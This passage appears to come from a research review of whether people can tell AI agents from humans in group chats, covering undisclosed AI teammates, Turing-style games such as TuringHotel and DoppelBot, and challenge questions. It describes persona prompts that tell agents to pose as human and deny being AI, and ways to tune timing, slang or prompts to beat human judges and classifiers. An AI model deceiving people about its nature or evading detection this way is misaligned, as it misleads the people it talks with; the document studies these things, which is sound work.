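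With 56 and 30 answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate differ by two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −19 to +23 points. A d′ of about 0.5 would fit the data, as would the 0.34 that interrogators achieved against GPT-4 in the 2024 Turing test. The true uncertainty is larger because up to three people judged the same manager. About ten human managers probably account for all 30 verdicts, so two or three stiff ones could have changed the result substantially.

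The human managers may also have been unusually easy to mistake for an AI. They were Prolific workers playing a role, and they had the same instructions as HUMA, which were to welcome members, share technical advice, keep the discussion positive and encourage people to take part. Anyone who follows these instructions carefully for ten minutes will sound a bit like a chatbot. Participants might have found it easier to tell an AI from an experienced manager or a friend.

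When participants explained their verdicts, 34% mentioned the speed or consistency of the replies, 28% mentioned wording, 23% empathy and 19% how natural the conversation felt. None of these cues reliably distinguished HUMA from a human. People who said "AI" because the grammar was suspiciously perfect were as likely to be judging a human as HUMA, and people said both had a natural flow. Speed was the most common reason even though the software had adjusted HUMA's speed to look human, so participants evidently kept using the cue after it had stopped being informative.

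Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat hypothesize that the delays, the typing indicator and the occasional silences made HUMA hard to spot. Their study can't test this, because every AI manager had all of these features. We therefore don't know whether people would have caught a version of HUMA that replied instantly more often.

The two authors worked for a company called Soofte and had a commercial interest in an agent that fits in. They later launched Humalike, which sells software for making AI agents behave more naturally in group chats. Its main product is a turn-taking service that determines when an agent should speak and has ready-made connections to WhatsApp and Telegram. The launch announcement describes HUMA as "a human-passing group facilitator", but 86 answers can't support a claim that strong. The company also says there that an earlier AI community manager of theirs was recognised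 at once because it talked over people and didn't stay quiet when it should have. This is an anecdote from people with a product to sell, but they had little reason to invent a failure, and it matches other developers' experience.

### What a delay hides and what it adds

*Deliberate Lab*, which describes a platform for experiments with people and AI agents, reports that when faster models came out, the agents replied too quickly and dominated the group chats, so the developers added a words-per-minute setting to slow them down. Typing delays are now a routine option in research software. *Dyadic* (2026) describes a platform where the researcher can give the AI participant a fixed delay, such as two seconds, or a random one. Yan and colleagues had their agents check the chat about every 25 seconds, with some random variation, and speak only some of the time.

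In the platform that *Deliberate Lab* (2025) describes, the speed setting later also came to influence which agent speaks when several want to. Agents set to type faster speak more often, as faster typists tend to among people.

There is less evidence on how delays affect people's suspicions. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, ran a small experiment with chatbots whose typing was visible letter by letter. Participants called a bot that typed very fast "unreal" and one that only hesitated "robotic", and they liked the hesitating bot less. They preferred a bot that hesitated and also went back to correct itself. But they knew they were talking to a chatbot, as did participants in the earlier studies where delays made bots seem more human, which Zhou and Hu point out. These studies therefore don't directly test whether delays make people mistake a bot for a person.

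A delay can also be a cue. In *AI or Human?* (2025), participants talked to a robot and had to work out whether a person or a language model was operating it. The researchers had added a delay to imitate human response times. Participants gave "response too slow" as a reason 53 times for the AI and 37 times for the human operator. People may expect quicker answers from a robot in front of them than from somebody in a group chat, so the right delay may differ between the two settings.

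The most direct evidence on text chat comes from *Who are you?*, in which an agent impersonated the lead author in chats with 20 of his friends. The agent waited at least ten seconds, as if reading, and then typed at 40 words per minute. Almost all its replies took about 25 seconds. The median human reply was close to that, at 26 seconds, but the human average was 35 seconds because some replies took much longer. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it, and none of the six mentioned response times. People apparently don't notice that a participant is never slow, but a program that measured the spread of the delays might, if it had enough messages.

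The friends did notice repetition, too many emojis and a reluctance to argue. One of them also found it odd that a message "responded to everything at once", like a closing summary. Better turn-taking could make that cue more common. Humalike's developers explain that their agent waits until people have stopped sending messages and then addresses everything it has seen. Waiting keeps it from interrupting, but people in a busy chat usually answer one or two points and leave the rest unanswered.

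## Undisclosed AI teammates in three-person task chats

Researchers had told the Mafia players and the Turing-test interrogators to expect a machine. Yan and colleagues instead put AI participants into three-person work chats without telling anybody, then asked the human members which of their teammates had been AI. The 786 participants did little or no better than guessing, while a fairly simple classifier identified the AI in 95% of its test groups. People also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, although in these chats it was one of the clearest signs of an AI.

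### The groups and their tasks

The participants were English-speaking adults from Prolific, most of them in Europe and Africa. They joined 471 groups of three, whose members went by Kevin, Stuart and Bob and had ten minutes to discuss one task by text. Some groups ranked twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the frozen woods of Minnesota. Others decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians. The rest invented a film plot about artificial general intelligence. Everyone started on the task alone so that they had something to say when the chat opened.

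Each group had three humans, two humans and one AI, or one human and two AIs. The AIs were either supportive or contrarian, and two AIs in the same group always shared a stance, so there were five kinds of group.

The researchers told participants only that they would be working with other participants. After the chat, each person rated both teammates on seven-point scales, including one for how human they seemed. They then labelled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure" and wrote a short explanation. Until this questionnaire, the researchers had not hinted that a teammate might be a machine. Participants made 1,572 judgments, 685 about AI teammates and 887 about humans.

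### The agents

Both kinds of agent had nearly the same persona prompt. It tells the model that it is a human participant in an online group chat and should sound as natural as possible, and it sets quotas for how people supposedly write. At least 90% of the language should be casual, about 30% should contain small mistakes, and at least 20% each should be in lower case, show uncertainty or mention everyday experiences. Messages should be 1 to 20 words long, and at least half should be short and unpolished. The prompt also forbids em dashes and tells the agent to deny being an AI if asked, for example with "lol, nope, just me here".

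Only a few lines of the prompt set an agent's stance. The supportive agent praises ideas, thanks people, asks what the others think and disagrees gently. The contrarian agent dismisses suggestions, interrupts agreement and sometimes sounds annoyed, using phrases such as "not convinced" and "idc" ("I don't care"). Participants noticed the difference, rating the supportive agents 5.77 out of 7 for supportiveness and the contrarian ones 4.47.

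A scheduler decided when the agents spoke. It checked the chat about every 25 seconds, varying the interval at random by up to a quarter, and each check gave the agent a 50% chance of writing a message. This meant about 24 checks and 12 messages in ten minutes. The groups averaged 35 messages, so an agent wrote roughly a third of them, an equal share in a group of three. An agent could not send more than three messages in a row. If two agents tried to speak at once, the program picked one at random and delayed the other by ten seconds.

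In the Mafia games, the model chose when to speak, whereas here a coin flip decided. This made the gaps between the agent's messages irregular, but it also meant that the agent answered questions addressed to it no faster than it joined conversations between the others. Someone who asked it a question would have waited about 37 seconds on average, in a chat where a new message appeared every 17 seconds.

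Neither the paper nor its supplement names the model behind the agents, but it was probably OpenAI's GPT-5. Two related papers name GPT-5 and describe agents with the same stances and schedule (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*; Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*). The timing also fits, because *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, dates the recruitment to August and September 2025, just after GPT-5 came out. The agents are therefore more than a year old, and newer models might be harder to detect.

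### What the participants could tell

Participants called 31.7% of their AI teammates AI, and 27.6% of their human ones. Sensitivity is therefore

d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) = −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12

Yan and colleagues report 0.117, after a small correction, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval just includes zero, so the result is compatible with either pure guessing or a very slight ability to tell AI from human. Even at the top of the interval, somebody choosing between one AI and one human would be right only about 57% of the time.

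These rates include the "Not sure" answers, although the paper describes excluding them. Excluding them raises both rates but barely changes d′, which becomes about 0.125.

The groups of two humans and one AI provide the fairest comparison, because each person in them judged one human and one AI teammate. In those groups, d′ was 0.02 for contrarian agents and −0.07 for supportive ones. It also didn't differ reliably from zero in any of the three tasks, including the film task, where the groups had spent ten minutes talking about AI.

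The small signal came from people who had two AI teammates. The hit rate was 27% to 28% in groups with one AI and 31.7% overall, which implies about 36% in groups with two. Two agents with the same stance and nearly the same instructions may have sounded suspiciously alike. *The Social Blindspot* also reports a hit rate of only 27% in groups with one supportive and one contrarian agent, which fits that explanation. But the paper found no reliable differences between kinds of group after correcting for the number of tests, so the pattern could be due to chance.

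AI teammates received an average rating of 5.10 out of 7 for seeming human, compared with 5.40 for real people. The difference is statistically significant, but at about 0.18 standard deviations it is far too small to be useful for judging any one teammate.

### Were some people better at it?

AI literacy didn't predict individual sensitivity. Among the 349 people with a literacy test score, the correlation was 0.075, which could easily be due to chance. Personality, gender, age, education, employment and region didn't predict sensitivity either.

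The data can't support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that participants were uniformly poor at the task, because each person made only two judgments. Someone good at spotting AI and someone guessing at random could both easily get two out of two. A measure this noisy would also hide all but the strongest links to literacy or age.

Many of the individual scores don't measure sensitivity, because people in all-human groups had no AI to detect and people with two AI teammates had no human to mistake for an AI. The paper still reports a d′ for all 786 participants, which is possible only if the calculation fills in a default value for the missing hit or false-alarm rate. The experiment therefore shows that participants did badly on average, but it doesn't rule out that some were good detectors. Identifying them would take many judgments from each person.

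### The classifier

The classifier was a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability, here the probability that a teammate was an AI. It used ten features of each teammate's messages over the whole chat. Seven came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that scores texts mainly by counting words in fixed categories:

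- function words
- emotional words
- negations
- positive or negative tone
- analytic style
- "authenticity", a score for how candid the language seems
- conversational language, such as "yeah", "lol" and "um"

The other three were the range of vocabulary, the average delay before a teammate's messages, and how much that delay varied. The researchers also gave the classifier the group's task as an input. They left out the number and length of the messages, even though *The Social Blindspot* reports that both kinds of agent wrote longer messages than people did.

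The classifier was tested on 149 groups of two humans and one AI using cross-validation, which means training on some groups, testing on the rest, and repeating until every group has been tested. All three members of a group were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier was never tested on a conversation it had partly trained on.

The classifier's AUC was 0.983. When it named the most AI-like member of each group, it was right in 142 of the 149 groups (95.3%), compared with 33.3% for guessing. Without the two timing features, the AUC was unchanged and the classifier was right in 144 groups (96.6%), so it didn't need timing. The agents' timing may still have differed from that of humans in ways these features would miss. They measured only delays after the previous message in the chat, not the gaps between an agent's own messages.

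This is much stronger evidence than the near-perfect F1 scores from the Mafia games, which may have come from memorisation. The model here used only ten main features for 447 teammates, so it could memorise little. Testing it on the same data it was fitted to raised the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.988.

One check looks odd, though. The researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times, so that a random member of each group counted as the AI, and the AUC averaged 0.585. A classifier trained on random labels should score about 0.5 on unseen groups, so the researchers probably tested the model on its training data in this check. An error of that size couldn't produce an AUC of 0.983.

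### How big is the gap between people and the classifier?

The classifier's 95.3% and the participants' 31.7% measure different things. The classifier had to identify one AI in a group that always contained one, while participants didn't know whether either teammate was an AI and could call both human. The classifier had also trained on dozens of conversations with the same agents.

Sensitivity (d′) allows a fairer comparison. Under the usual normal-curve assumptions, an AUC of 0.983 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0, compared with 0.12 for all participants and roughly zero for those in groups with one AI. Different thresholds for saying "AI" can't explain a gap that large. The chats clearly contained enough information to identify the agents, but participants didn't use it.

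The paper also reports an AUC of 0.527 for a second model, which used the same kinds of features to predict whether a participant would say "AI", whether or not that was correct. This figure does not measure the participants' accuracy. The model barely beat guessing, so the participants weren't using the ten features consistently, either correctly or incorrectly, although two of the features had small effects.

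### The reversed cue

The table shows how five of the features relate to the odds that a participant said "AI" rather than "Human" and to the odds that the teammate was an AI. Each figure is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a teammate scores one standard deviation higher on that feature and the other features are held constant, so 1 means no effect. The figures for what participants said cover all the groups, while those for what the teammate actually was cover only groups with two humans and one AI.

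| Feature | Odds that a participant said "AI" | Odds that the teammate was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational language | × 0.79 | × 10.8 |
| Function words | × 0.96 (could be chance) | × 0.25 |
| Positive tone | × 1.11 (could be chance) | × 3.1 |
| Range of vocabulary | × 1.00 (could be chance) | × 1.5 |
| Delay before messages | × 0.81 | × 0.95 (could be chance) |

Participants were slightly less likely to suspect teammates who used a lot of conversational language, although those teammates were far more likely to be AIs. The same mistake appears in the participants' explanations, where "slang" was one of the words most typical of people who had taken an AI for a human.

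The persona prompt probably created this cue. It requires casual language almost all the time and includes examples such as "lol", "haha" and "Hmm maybe". People working on a survival ranking for ten minutes are often less chatty than that, so an agent that follows the prompt closely will sound more casual than its human teammates, who will take this as evidence that it is human. Something similar happened in the three-party Turing test, where interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over the real person in most games. But Yan and colleagues gave every agent a persona prompt, so they couldn't measure how much of the cue was due to the prompt.

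The agents used fewer function words, perhaps because they were prompted to write short, unpolished messages. This is harder to notice, since few readers count function words. An example in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* begins "yeah, totally" and then lists "canvas, hand ax, steel wool/lighter, warm clothes". It sounds conversational and has hardly any function words. A person would also struggle to judge the agents' wider vocabulary.

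A more positive tone pointed to an AI in the classifier, but cheerfulness isn't a general sign of AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* compared each kind of agent with humans separately and found that the supportive agents were more positive than people, while the contrarian agents were less positive. The positive weight in the classifier doesn't mean that both kinds sounded cheerful, because a feature's weight in a regression depends on the other features in it.

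Reply speed also misled participants, who were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly. "Fast" was the most typical word both in explanations that correctly identified an AI and in those that wrongly accused a human. But in the groups with one AI, delays didn't distinguish the agents from the humans. Across all the groups, the agents were somewhat slower, as one might expect, since they checked the chat only every 25 seconds.

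Participants may have relied on their general impression of a teammate rather than on the features that identified the agents. Yan and colleagues compared pairs of teammates to see whether those who were similar in one respect were also similar in another. Teammates who used similar language tended to be the same kind, human or AI (a correlation of 0.455), but the correlation between similar language and similar verdicts was zero. Similar verdicts did correlate with similar ratings of trust and humanness, at 0.247. Participants gave those ratings just before their verdicts, so some of that correlation may reflect a wish to be consistent.

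### Would the classifier recognise a different agent?

The test groups contained people who were not in the training data, but the agents were the same kind as in training. Every agent had one of two prompts, which differed only in the lines about stance, and presumably ran on the same model. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise agents with these prompts rather than AI participants in general.

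A different prompt could easily defeat the classifier. Conversational language is a strong sign of an AI only if the prompt pushes the AI to sound casual. Without such a prompt, a model usually writes complete, tidy sentences, so it might score lower than people on this feature and be rated more human. A developer who knew about the classifier could also prompt the model to use more function words and less slang, or have software reject messages that scored as too AI-like.

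Researchers could use the existing data to partly test whether the classifier generalizes. They could train it on the supportive agents and test it on the contrarian ones, or train it on two tasks and test it on the third. The first test would be harder because the two kinds of agent differ from humans in opposite directions in tone. Neither test would show whether the classifier works on a different model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that other agents and tasks may produce different cues.

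The classifier also had a whole ten-minute chat to analyze. Only a tenth of teammates wrote 67 words or fewer, which is about as much as a typical player wrote in the Mafia games. Someone who posts two or three short messages in a busy chat gives a classifier much less text to analyze.

### One experiment in several papers

Replication in a separate sample would strengthen the finding about human judges, but the team's related papers don't clearly provide it. *The Social Blindspot* certainly reports the same experiment. In both papers, participants identified 245 human teammates as AI and 495 as human, and were unsure about 147.

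The earlier paper has 855 judgments of AI teammates instead of 685 because it includes the groups with one supportive and one contrarian agent. The extra 170 correspond to 85 people with two AI teammates each. The earlier paper analysed detection in 871 people, and subtracting those 85 leaves exactly 786. The paper focuses mainly on how the agents affected the groups. Contrarian agents made people feel less safe about speaking up, and supportive agents improved the discussion in groups with two humans. These effects remained when the researchers accounted for each person's success at detecting AI.

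It is less clear whether the other papers use separate samples. Jin and colleagues studied 217 people who discussed the self-driving car, and participants detected 23.7% of the contrarian agents and 28.8% of the supportive ones. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* covers 212 people who did the survival task. The main experiment had 215 people in comparable groups for each of those tasks, and all these papers cite the same pilot study of 15 people. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) covers 224 students and lists the same ethics approval number as the main study.

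All this suggests the samples overlap heavily. But Jin and colleagues describe their participants as university students aged 18 to 27, while only 16% of the 905 people in the main experiment were under 25 and only 7% gave their occupation as student. If these are the same people, one of the descriptions must be wrong. Until the researchers explain how the samples relate, it is safest to count these papers as one experiment.

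### Would a warning have helped?

Yan and colleagues explain the participants' poor results partly with truth-default theory, the idea that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Participants thought they were chatting with people, so they would have had no reason to look for signs of a machine.

This probably reduced the evidence available to them. A suspicious member could have asked trick questions or typed nonsense, which worked well in the three-party Turing test, or compared the two teammates during the chat. These participants were instead trying to rank items such as steel wool and whiskey. They learned that AI was a possibility only after the chat was over, so they had to judge from memory.

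A trusting attitude can't be the whole explanation, because people readily suspected AI once the questionnaire raised the possibility. They called 29% of all their teammates AI, were unsure about another 16%, and mistook more than a quarter of the real people for AI. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate were nearly equal. If people had noticed useful differences during the chat but been too trusting to act on them, both rates would have been low, with a clear gap between them. The missing warning can explain the nearly equal rates only if it affected what people noticed or did during the chat.

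A warning might not help much if people then looked for the wrong signs. Participants who expected a machine to be fast and formal would have watched for those traits, which the agents lacked. They might have accused more teammates, human and AI, without getting better at telling them apart. The Mafia players knew an AI was among them and still did no better than guessing when the AI was the larger model, though people who know to look for an AI do considerably better in some other games.

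Telling people which cues to look for might work better than a general warning. In these chats, the advice would have been to suspect the teammate who used the most slang. That would probably work only until somebody changed the AI's prompt, and it would be unfair to people who naturally use slang. An experiment could test this with the same agents and tasks by randomly assigning people to receive no warning, a general warning or specific advice. Yan and colleagues list the lack of a warning as a limitation, but they had no warned group for comparison.

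## Games in which players look for the AI: TuringHotel, the Turing Game and DoppelBot

Nobody told the people in Yan and colleagues' task chats that a machine might be present, so they had no reason to test their teammates. In TuringHotel, the Turing Game and DoppelBot, players know they are looking for an AI and can question everyone in the chat. Players did clearly better than guessing in all three games. It is hard to say how much the warning helped, because the AI participants were also older or smaller models than those in the task chats, and some were barely disguised.

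### TuringHotel

In TuringHotel, Di Maio and colleagues placed 17 people and 19 AI agents in rooms of four for three-minute chats. A program assigned the participants to rooms and labelled them A, B, C and D, and they could talk about anything. At the end of each chat, every participant, including the agents, had to say which participants were human without knowing how many there were. Participants then returned to a waiting area and could join a new room.

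The agents ran on small models that anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Dolphin 3.0, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their prompts did little to help them pass as human. One described the model as a lazy AI assistant that follows instructions. Another had it play a 62-year-old librarian who writes formally and supplies timelines and references, a style that doesn't blend into a three-minute chat. Di Maio and colleagues kept the prompts general to show that ordinary agents could join the game without special preparation.

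Message length, message count and spelling all distinguished the agents from people. People averaged 5.3 words per message, and the agents averaged more than three times as many. The agents also sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people did, and in most rooms they produced between 60% and 95% of the chat. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents, even though the count ignored common slang and abbreviations.

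Spelling may have affected the players' guesses. Qwen2.5-14B misspelled words nearly as often as people did and was the hardest model to identify, at 64% accuracy. gpt-oss-20b made the fewest spelling mistakes and was the easiest, at 74%. With only four models, this could be a coincidence. Message length seems to have mattered less, because Dolphin's messages were about twice as long as the other models' but it wasn't the easiest to identify.

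### What an accuracy of 72% means here

The people in TuringHotel had an accuracy of 0.721, and the models acting as judges had 0.469. According to Di Maio and colleagues, an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. Each of the three other participants is either human or not, so there are eight possible answers. A random answer would be right 12.5% of the time, and the human players did almost six times as well.

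Their other results suggest that the score actually counts individual labels. The players' precision was 0.500 and their recall was 0.658. The discussion of these figures treats "human" as the thing to find. Suppose that a share p of the people and agents being judged were human. The players correctly named 0.658p of them and missed 0.342p. A precision of 0.5 means that for every human they named, they also named one AI, which adds another 0.658p of mistakes. The total error is then

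0.342p + 0.658p = p

and accuracy is 1 − p. A judge who called everyone an AI would be wrong about the humans and nobody else, so that judge's accuracy would also be 1 − p. If the score counts labels, the players' 72.1% is what they would have got by calling everyone an AI. It also implies that about 28% of those they judged were human, or fewer than one of the three others in a typical room, which fits a chat in which agents wrote most of the messages.

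A chart caption in the same paper instead treats "AI" as the label to detect. The best constant answer is then "human", which again scores 72.1%. The match would be only approximate if the published precision and recall are averages over judges. Di Maio and colleagues also report a separate accuracy for each model, which is easy to calculate from individual labels but makes little sense for an answer about a whole room. The comparison with 12.5% therefore probably doesn't hold.

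The players could still tell people from machines to some extent. If humans are treated as the target, the same figures mean that the players recognised about 66% of the humans and mistook about 25% of the AI agents for humans. This gives a d′ of 1.07, compared with 0.12 in Yan and colleagues' task chats, and d′ is the same if AI agents are the target instead. Always giving the same answer was hard to beat on accuracy because one kind of participant was much more common than the other.

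### The Turing Game

In the Turing Game, two people and one bot chat online, each identified only by a colour. Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues describe the game in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). There is no time limit. Each person can make one accusation, and the people win only if both accuse the bot. Two people guessing at random would win 25% of the time.

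The people won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss. In another 25% of all games, somebody gave up, perhaps because they couldn't decide or had lost interest. If those games are all counted as losses, the people won 54%, still more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

The score for pairs also implies that individual players were right between 76% and 88% of the time on average. The lower figure applies if the two players were always right or wrong together, and the higher one if at least one of them was right in every game. Under the formula for a choice between two candidates, this range corresponds to a d′ between about 1.0 and 1.7. Interrogators in the three-party Turing test reached only about 0.5 against GPT-4.5 without a persona. The bots in the Turing Game may have been weaker, but its players also had the advantage that both could see every message and each had a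 reason to help the other recognise them. In the Turing test, the human witness couldn't see what the machine was writing.

One of the bot prompts describes James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan who is curious but not particularly polite. It tells the bot to write short messages in the style of the other players and to speak only when a person would. But it also requires the bot to respond whenever somebody mentions it or asks the group a question. People often skip questions, so this requirement probably made the bot easier to find.

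The human players' win rate rose to around 80% over the first two to three minutes of a game, or 15 to 20 messages, and then levelled off. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that good judgment needs time and that a two-minute limit, as in "Human or Not?", may force people to guess. This is plausible, but the players chose when to vote, so games that ended early may have included more careless players, who would have done badly in a long game too. Randomly assigning time limits would separate the two explanations.

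Some players may also be much better at spotting bots than others. Lewandowski and colleagues rated each player based on wins and losses, then recalculated the bots' results so that games between highly rated players counted most. The win rate of one bot, AllTalker, fell from 25% to 12%. Part of that fall is automatic, because players earn a high rating by beating these same bots. The number of games was also small. Ratings are still a better way to look for skilled detectors than the task chats, where each person made only two judgments.

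### How DoppelBot copies a pupil

DoppelBot puts three to five middle-school pupils in a chat with an equal number of AI doubles, each claiming to be one of the pupils. Schumacher and colleagues tested it at a summer camp, in games with three pupils and three doubles. The pupils sat in the same room but couldn't see each other's laptop screens, and they weren't allowed to talk or gesture. Before playing, each pupil filled in a form with their name, school grade, favourite animal, hobby and a fun fact, which the game gave to the pupil's double.

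Every player, human or AI, appears in the chat under a colour and an animal code name. A round starts with a question that everyone must answer, such as which superpower they would choose. The players chat freely until 100 seconds are up, and then the pupils vote on whom to remove. A player leaves only if a majority votes to remove them. The pupils win by removing all the doubles within three rounds.

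Each double runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and handles every new message in three steps:

1. The model reads the whole chat and decides whether to respond, giving a reason, such as that somebody has just accused it of being an AI.
2. If it decides to respond, a second prompt turns that reason into a plain reply of one to ten words.
3. A third prompt rewrites the reply in the pupil's style, using only the messages that this pupil has sent so far in the game.

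Because of the last step, a double copies its pupil better as the game goes on. At the start it has nothing to copy, so it writes in lower case without punctuation and makes an occasional typing error. The first prompt also describes the model as one of the three humans and lists being asked a question as a common reason to respond.

### How well the pupils did

The pupils cast 79.3% of their votes for an AI on the first day of the study and 86.7% on the second. In the first round, a random vote has a 60% chance of being for an AI. That chance falls to 50% once the group has removed one double and to 33% after two, but it rises to 75% if the group removes a pupil by mistake. Later rounds are therefore harder for a group that plays well, so the pupils' scores are probably further above chance than a comparison with 60% suggests.

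A pupil can also vote correctly just by choosing their own double. But if all three pupils do this, each double gets one vote and nobody leaves the game. For anyone to be voted out, at least one pupil has to believe a classmate's claim about which player is the fake. Two players claim to be that classmate, so a pupil who couldn't tell them apart would trust the wrong one half the time. The published figures for correct votes don't separate this harder judgment from the easier one of voting for one's own double.

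The improvement between the two days had a p-value of .10, so a difference this large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. A second analysis, of 215 votes, gave stronger evidence of improvement (p < .05), with the odds of a correct vote estimated to be about 1.5 times as high on the second day. This analysis adjusted for the number of players left but not for the number of doubles among them, which determines the chance level.

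The doubles imitated the pupils better on the second day. Before playing, the pupils had filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the doubles' messages became more like theirs on all four measures that Schumacher and colleagues used. One pupil was alarmed when a double used the slang "no cap" ("no lie"), which nobody had taught it. The two researchers who read the full transcripts were correct about 92% of the time for both days, which suggests that the task hadn't become easier.

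Practice is the obvious explanation, and several pupils said that by the second day they knew which patterns to look for. But they had also spent more time together at the camp, and pupils who know each other better have more to ask about. One said they hadn't known anyone at first and got to know people as the game went on. Testing pupils who were already friends but new to the game would have helped separate the two effects.

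### From grammar to the colour of the wall

The pupils' early theories about AI were mostly about wording. Pupils often mistakenly voted out classmates who used correct spelling and grammar. In a first game, one pupil removed two humans, one for spamming the chat and the other for "talking like an AI". Other wording cues worked: one double called people "fam", which a pupil said nobody had used for about three years, and several doubles kept repeating the same sentence.

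Behaviour and timing also helped pupils spot the doubles. Pupils noticed that doubles were often the first to answer the opening question, and that one denied being a fake faster than anybody could type. The doubles wrote about 33 characters per message, compared with fewer than nine for the pupils, but sent only about half as many messages. In TuringHotel the agents talked more, so suspecting whoever talks most would work there but fail in the pupils' game.

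Schumacher and colleagues sorted messages from a random sample of 50 rounds by what the sender was doing. The table shows how the mix changed.

| Type of message | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the opening question | 40.1% | 39.7% |
| Irrelevant or chaotic | 37.7% | 9.0% |
| Coordinating votes | 12.6% | 24.4% |
| Following the group's choice | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Using something the AI can't know or do | 3.0% | 15.4% |

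The last row, which rose fivefold, includes questions about shared context. One pupil asked "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" and another asked a player for their full last name. Somebody also asked how many people were in the chat. The double answered six, counting every participant, but the pupils knew that only three were people. One pupil told the others not to answer questions, which may have been a good tactic because the model's prompt lists being asked a question as a reason to respond.

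Because the pupils knew each other, they also had a cue that didn't depend on asking questions. The doubles kept announcing the hobbies and favourite animals from the form, and one pupil explained that people who already know each other's favourite things have no reason to mention them. A model with a profile of somebody tends to use it, and a friend can recognise this as odd even if every fact is correct.

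Correct votes rose as players shifted towards using what the AI can't know or do, but the study can't show that one caused the other. Coordination also rose, and a group that agrees on a target will cast more correct votes when its best detector is right, but also more wrong ones when that person is mistaken.

### Why the question about the wall works, and its limits

A model that can't see the wall has to guess its color, however well it writes. Many walls are white, so a double that guesses white will often be right. Asking several questions makes it harder to pass by guessing. A double with a one in three chance on each of three unrelated questions would answer all of them correctly about one time in 27.

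In a group chat, only the first answer to a question about the room is good evidence, because everyone can read it. DoppelBot's doubles read the whole chat before each reply, so once a pupil types "blue", every double can give the same answer. It is safer to ask each player something different, or something that only the two people concerned would know.

Strangers have much less shared knowledge to test each other on. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, interrogators asked witnesses about their surroundings, including the time, the weather and what was outside the window. An interrogator usually can't check the answers, so a model only has to invent something reasonable. An agent with internet access could also look up the weather in the city it claims to live in. Interrogators sometimes asked what was at the bottom right of the screen, which is a better question because two strangers using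 the same website see the same layout. But a developer can describe the layout in the prompt, as Jones and Bergen did.

People who have talked on a forum for years share a past, but much of it is public and may have been in a model's training data. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on comments by very active Reddit users. With no internet access and no list of candidates, the model named the right account for 69% of the users. A model that can recognise a person's writing this well may also be able to recall some of what they wrote about. Private messages and offline meetings remain useful sources of questions, as long as both people remember them.

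The Turing Game may have included both situations. Most of its players were in Austria, and some of them used a stand with four playing stations at the Ars Electronica festival. Two people at that stand could have asked each other about the room, an option that players in different countries would not have had.

### Catching a chatbot with one question

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bot or Human?*, proposed FLAIR, a test that uses a single question to find out whether a stranger is a language model. The question can be easy for people and hard for models, or the other way round. They tried each type on ten people, who had 10 or 30 seconds per question, and on several models. The table shows some results from a later revision of the paper.

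| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter appears in a string | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Respell a word by swapping letters according to a rule | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Count the islands on a small map made of symbols | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Pick out the ASCII pictures that show, say, a cat | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Multiply two four-digit numbers, to within 10% | 2% | 99% | not tested |

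ASCII pictures are drawings made of keyboard characters. The other tasks that people found easy were already unreliable for detecting AI when Wang and colleagues tested them, because GPT-4 solved them perfectly when prompted to write a short program. The researchers expected future models to recognise by themselves when to write a program, and warned that their method might not last.

Questions that are hard for people have a different weakness. They catch a model that displays its knowledge, but a model instructed to pass as human can reply "no idea lol". Turing described a similar tactic in 1950, when he imagined a respondent who took half a minute to answer an addition problem and got it wrong.

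Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024), in *Are You Human?*, tested similar questions on nine models playing either a car salesman or a scammer posing as a tax agent. Simple puzzles about letters, words and numbers exposed the models in 78% of cases. Messages that tried to make them drop the role, such as jailbreaks, worked only 23% of the time. The models often failed the puzzles because they ignored them and carried on selling cars, which a real salesman might also do. They did better when given the same puzzles without a role to play.

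People passed these puzzles 78% of the time, so a group that expelled everyone who failed would lose about a fifth of its human members. The 78% excludes 37 of the 93 participants, whose answers Gressel and colleagues rejected because the participants appeared to have used AI or had finished too quickly. In a companion study of the role-breaking messages, 20 of 41 participants were using AI to write their replies, and some gave themselves away by answering fluently in Zulu and Hmong. A challenge question can therefore catch a person who pastes in chatbot text but can't distinguish that person from an AI participant.

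Since then, many tests of this kind have stopped working. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites several studies in which language models got past the usual safeguards of online surveys, including attention-check questions and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Tests that use ASCII art have lasted longer. *Perceptual Gaps* (April 2026) found that none of the leading models tested could read any of the words hidden in ASCII art, whether they received it as text or as an image. Developers have released stronger models since, so this may no longer be true.

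ASCII art is awkward to use in a group chat. The pictures in FLAIR were 64 characters wide and 64 high, or 4,096 characters, while the Turing Game allows 255 per message. A phone would also break up the lines and make the picture unreadable for people. If a member doesn't answer, the others can't tell whether it is a machine that can't solve the puzzle or a person who doesn't want to solve puzzles for strangers.

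### Language models as judges

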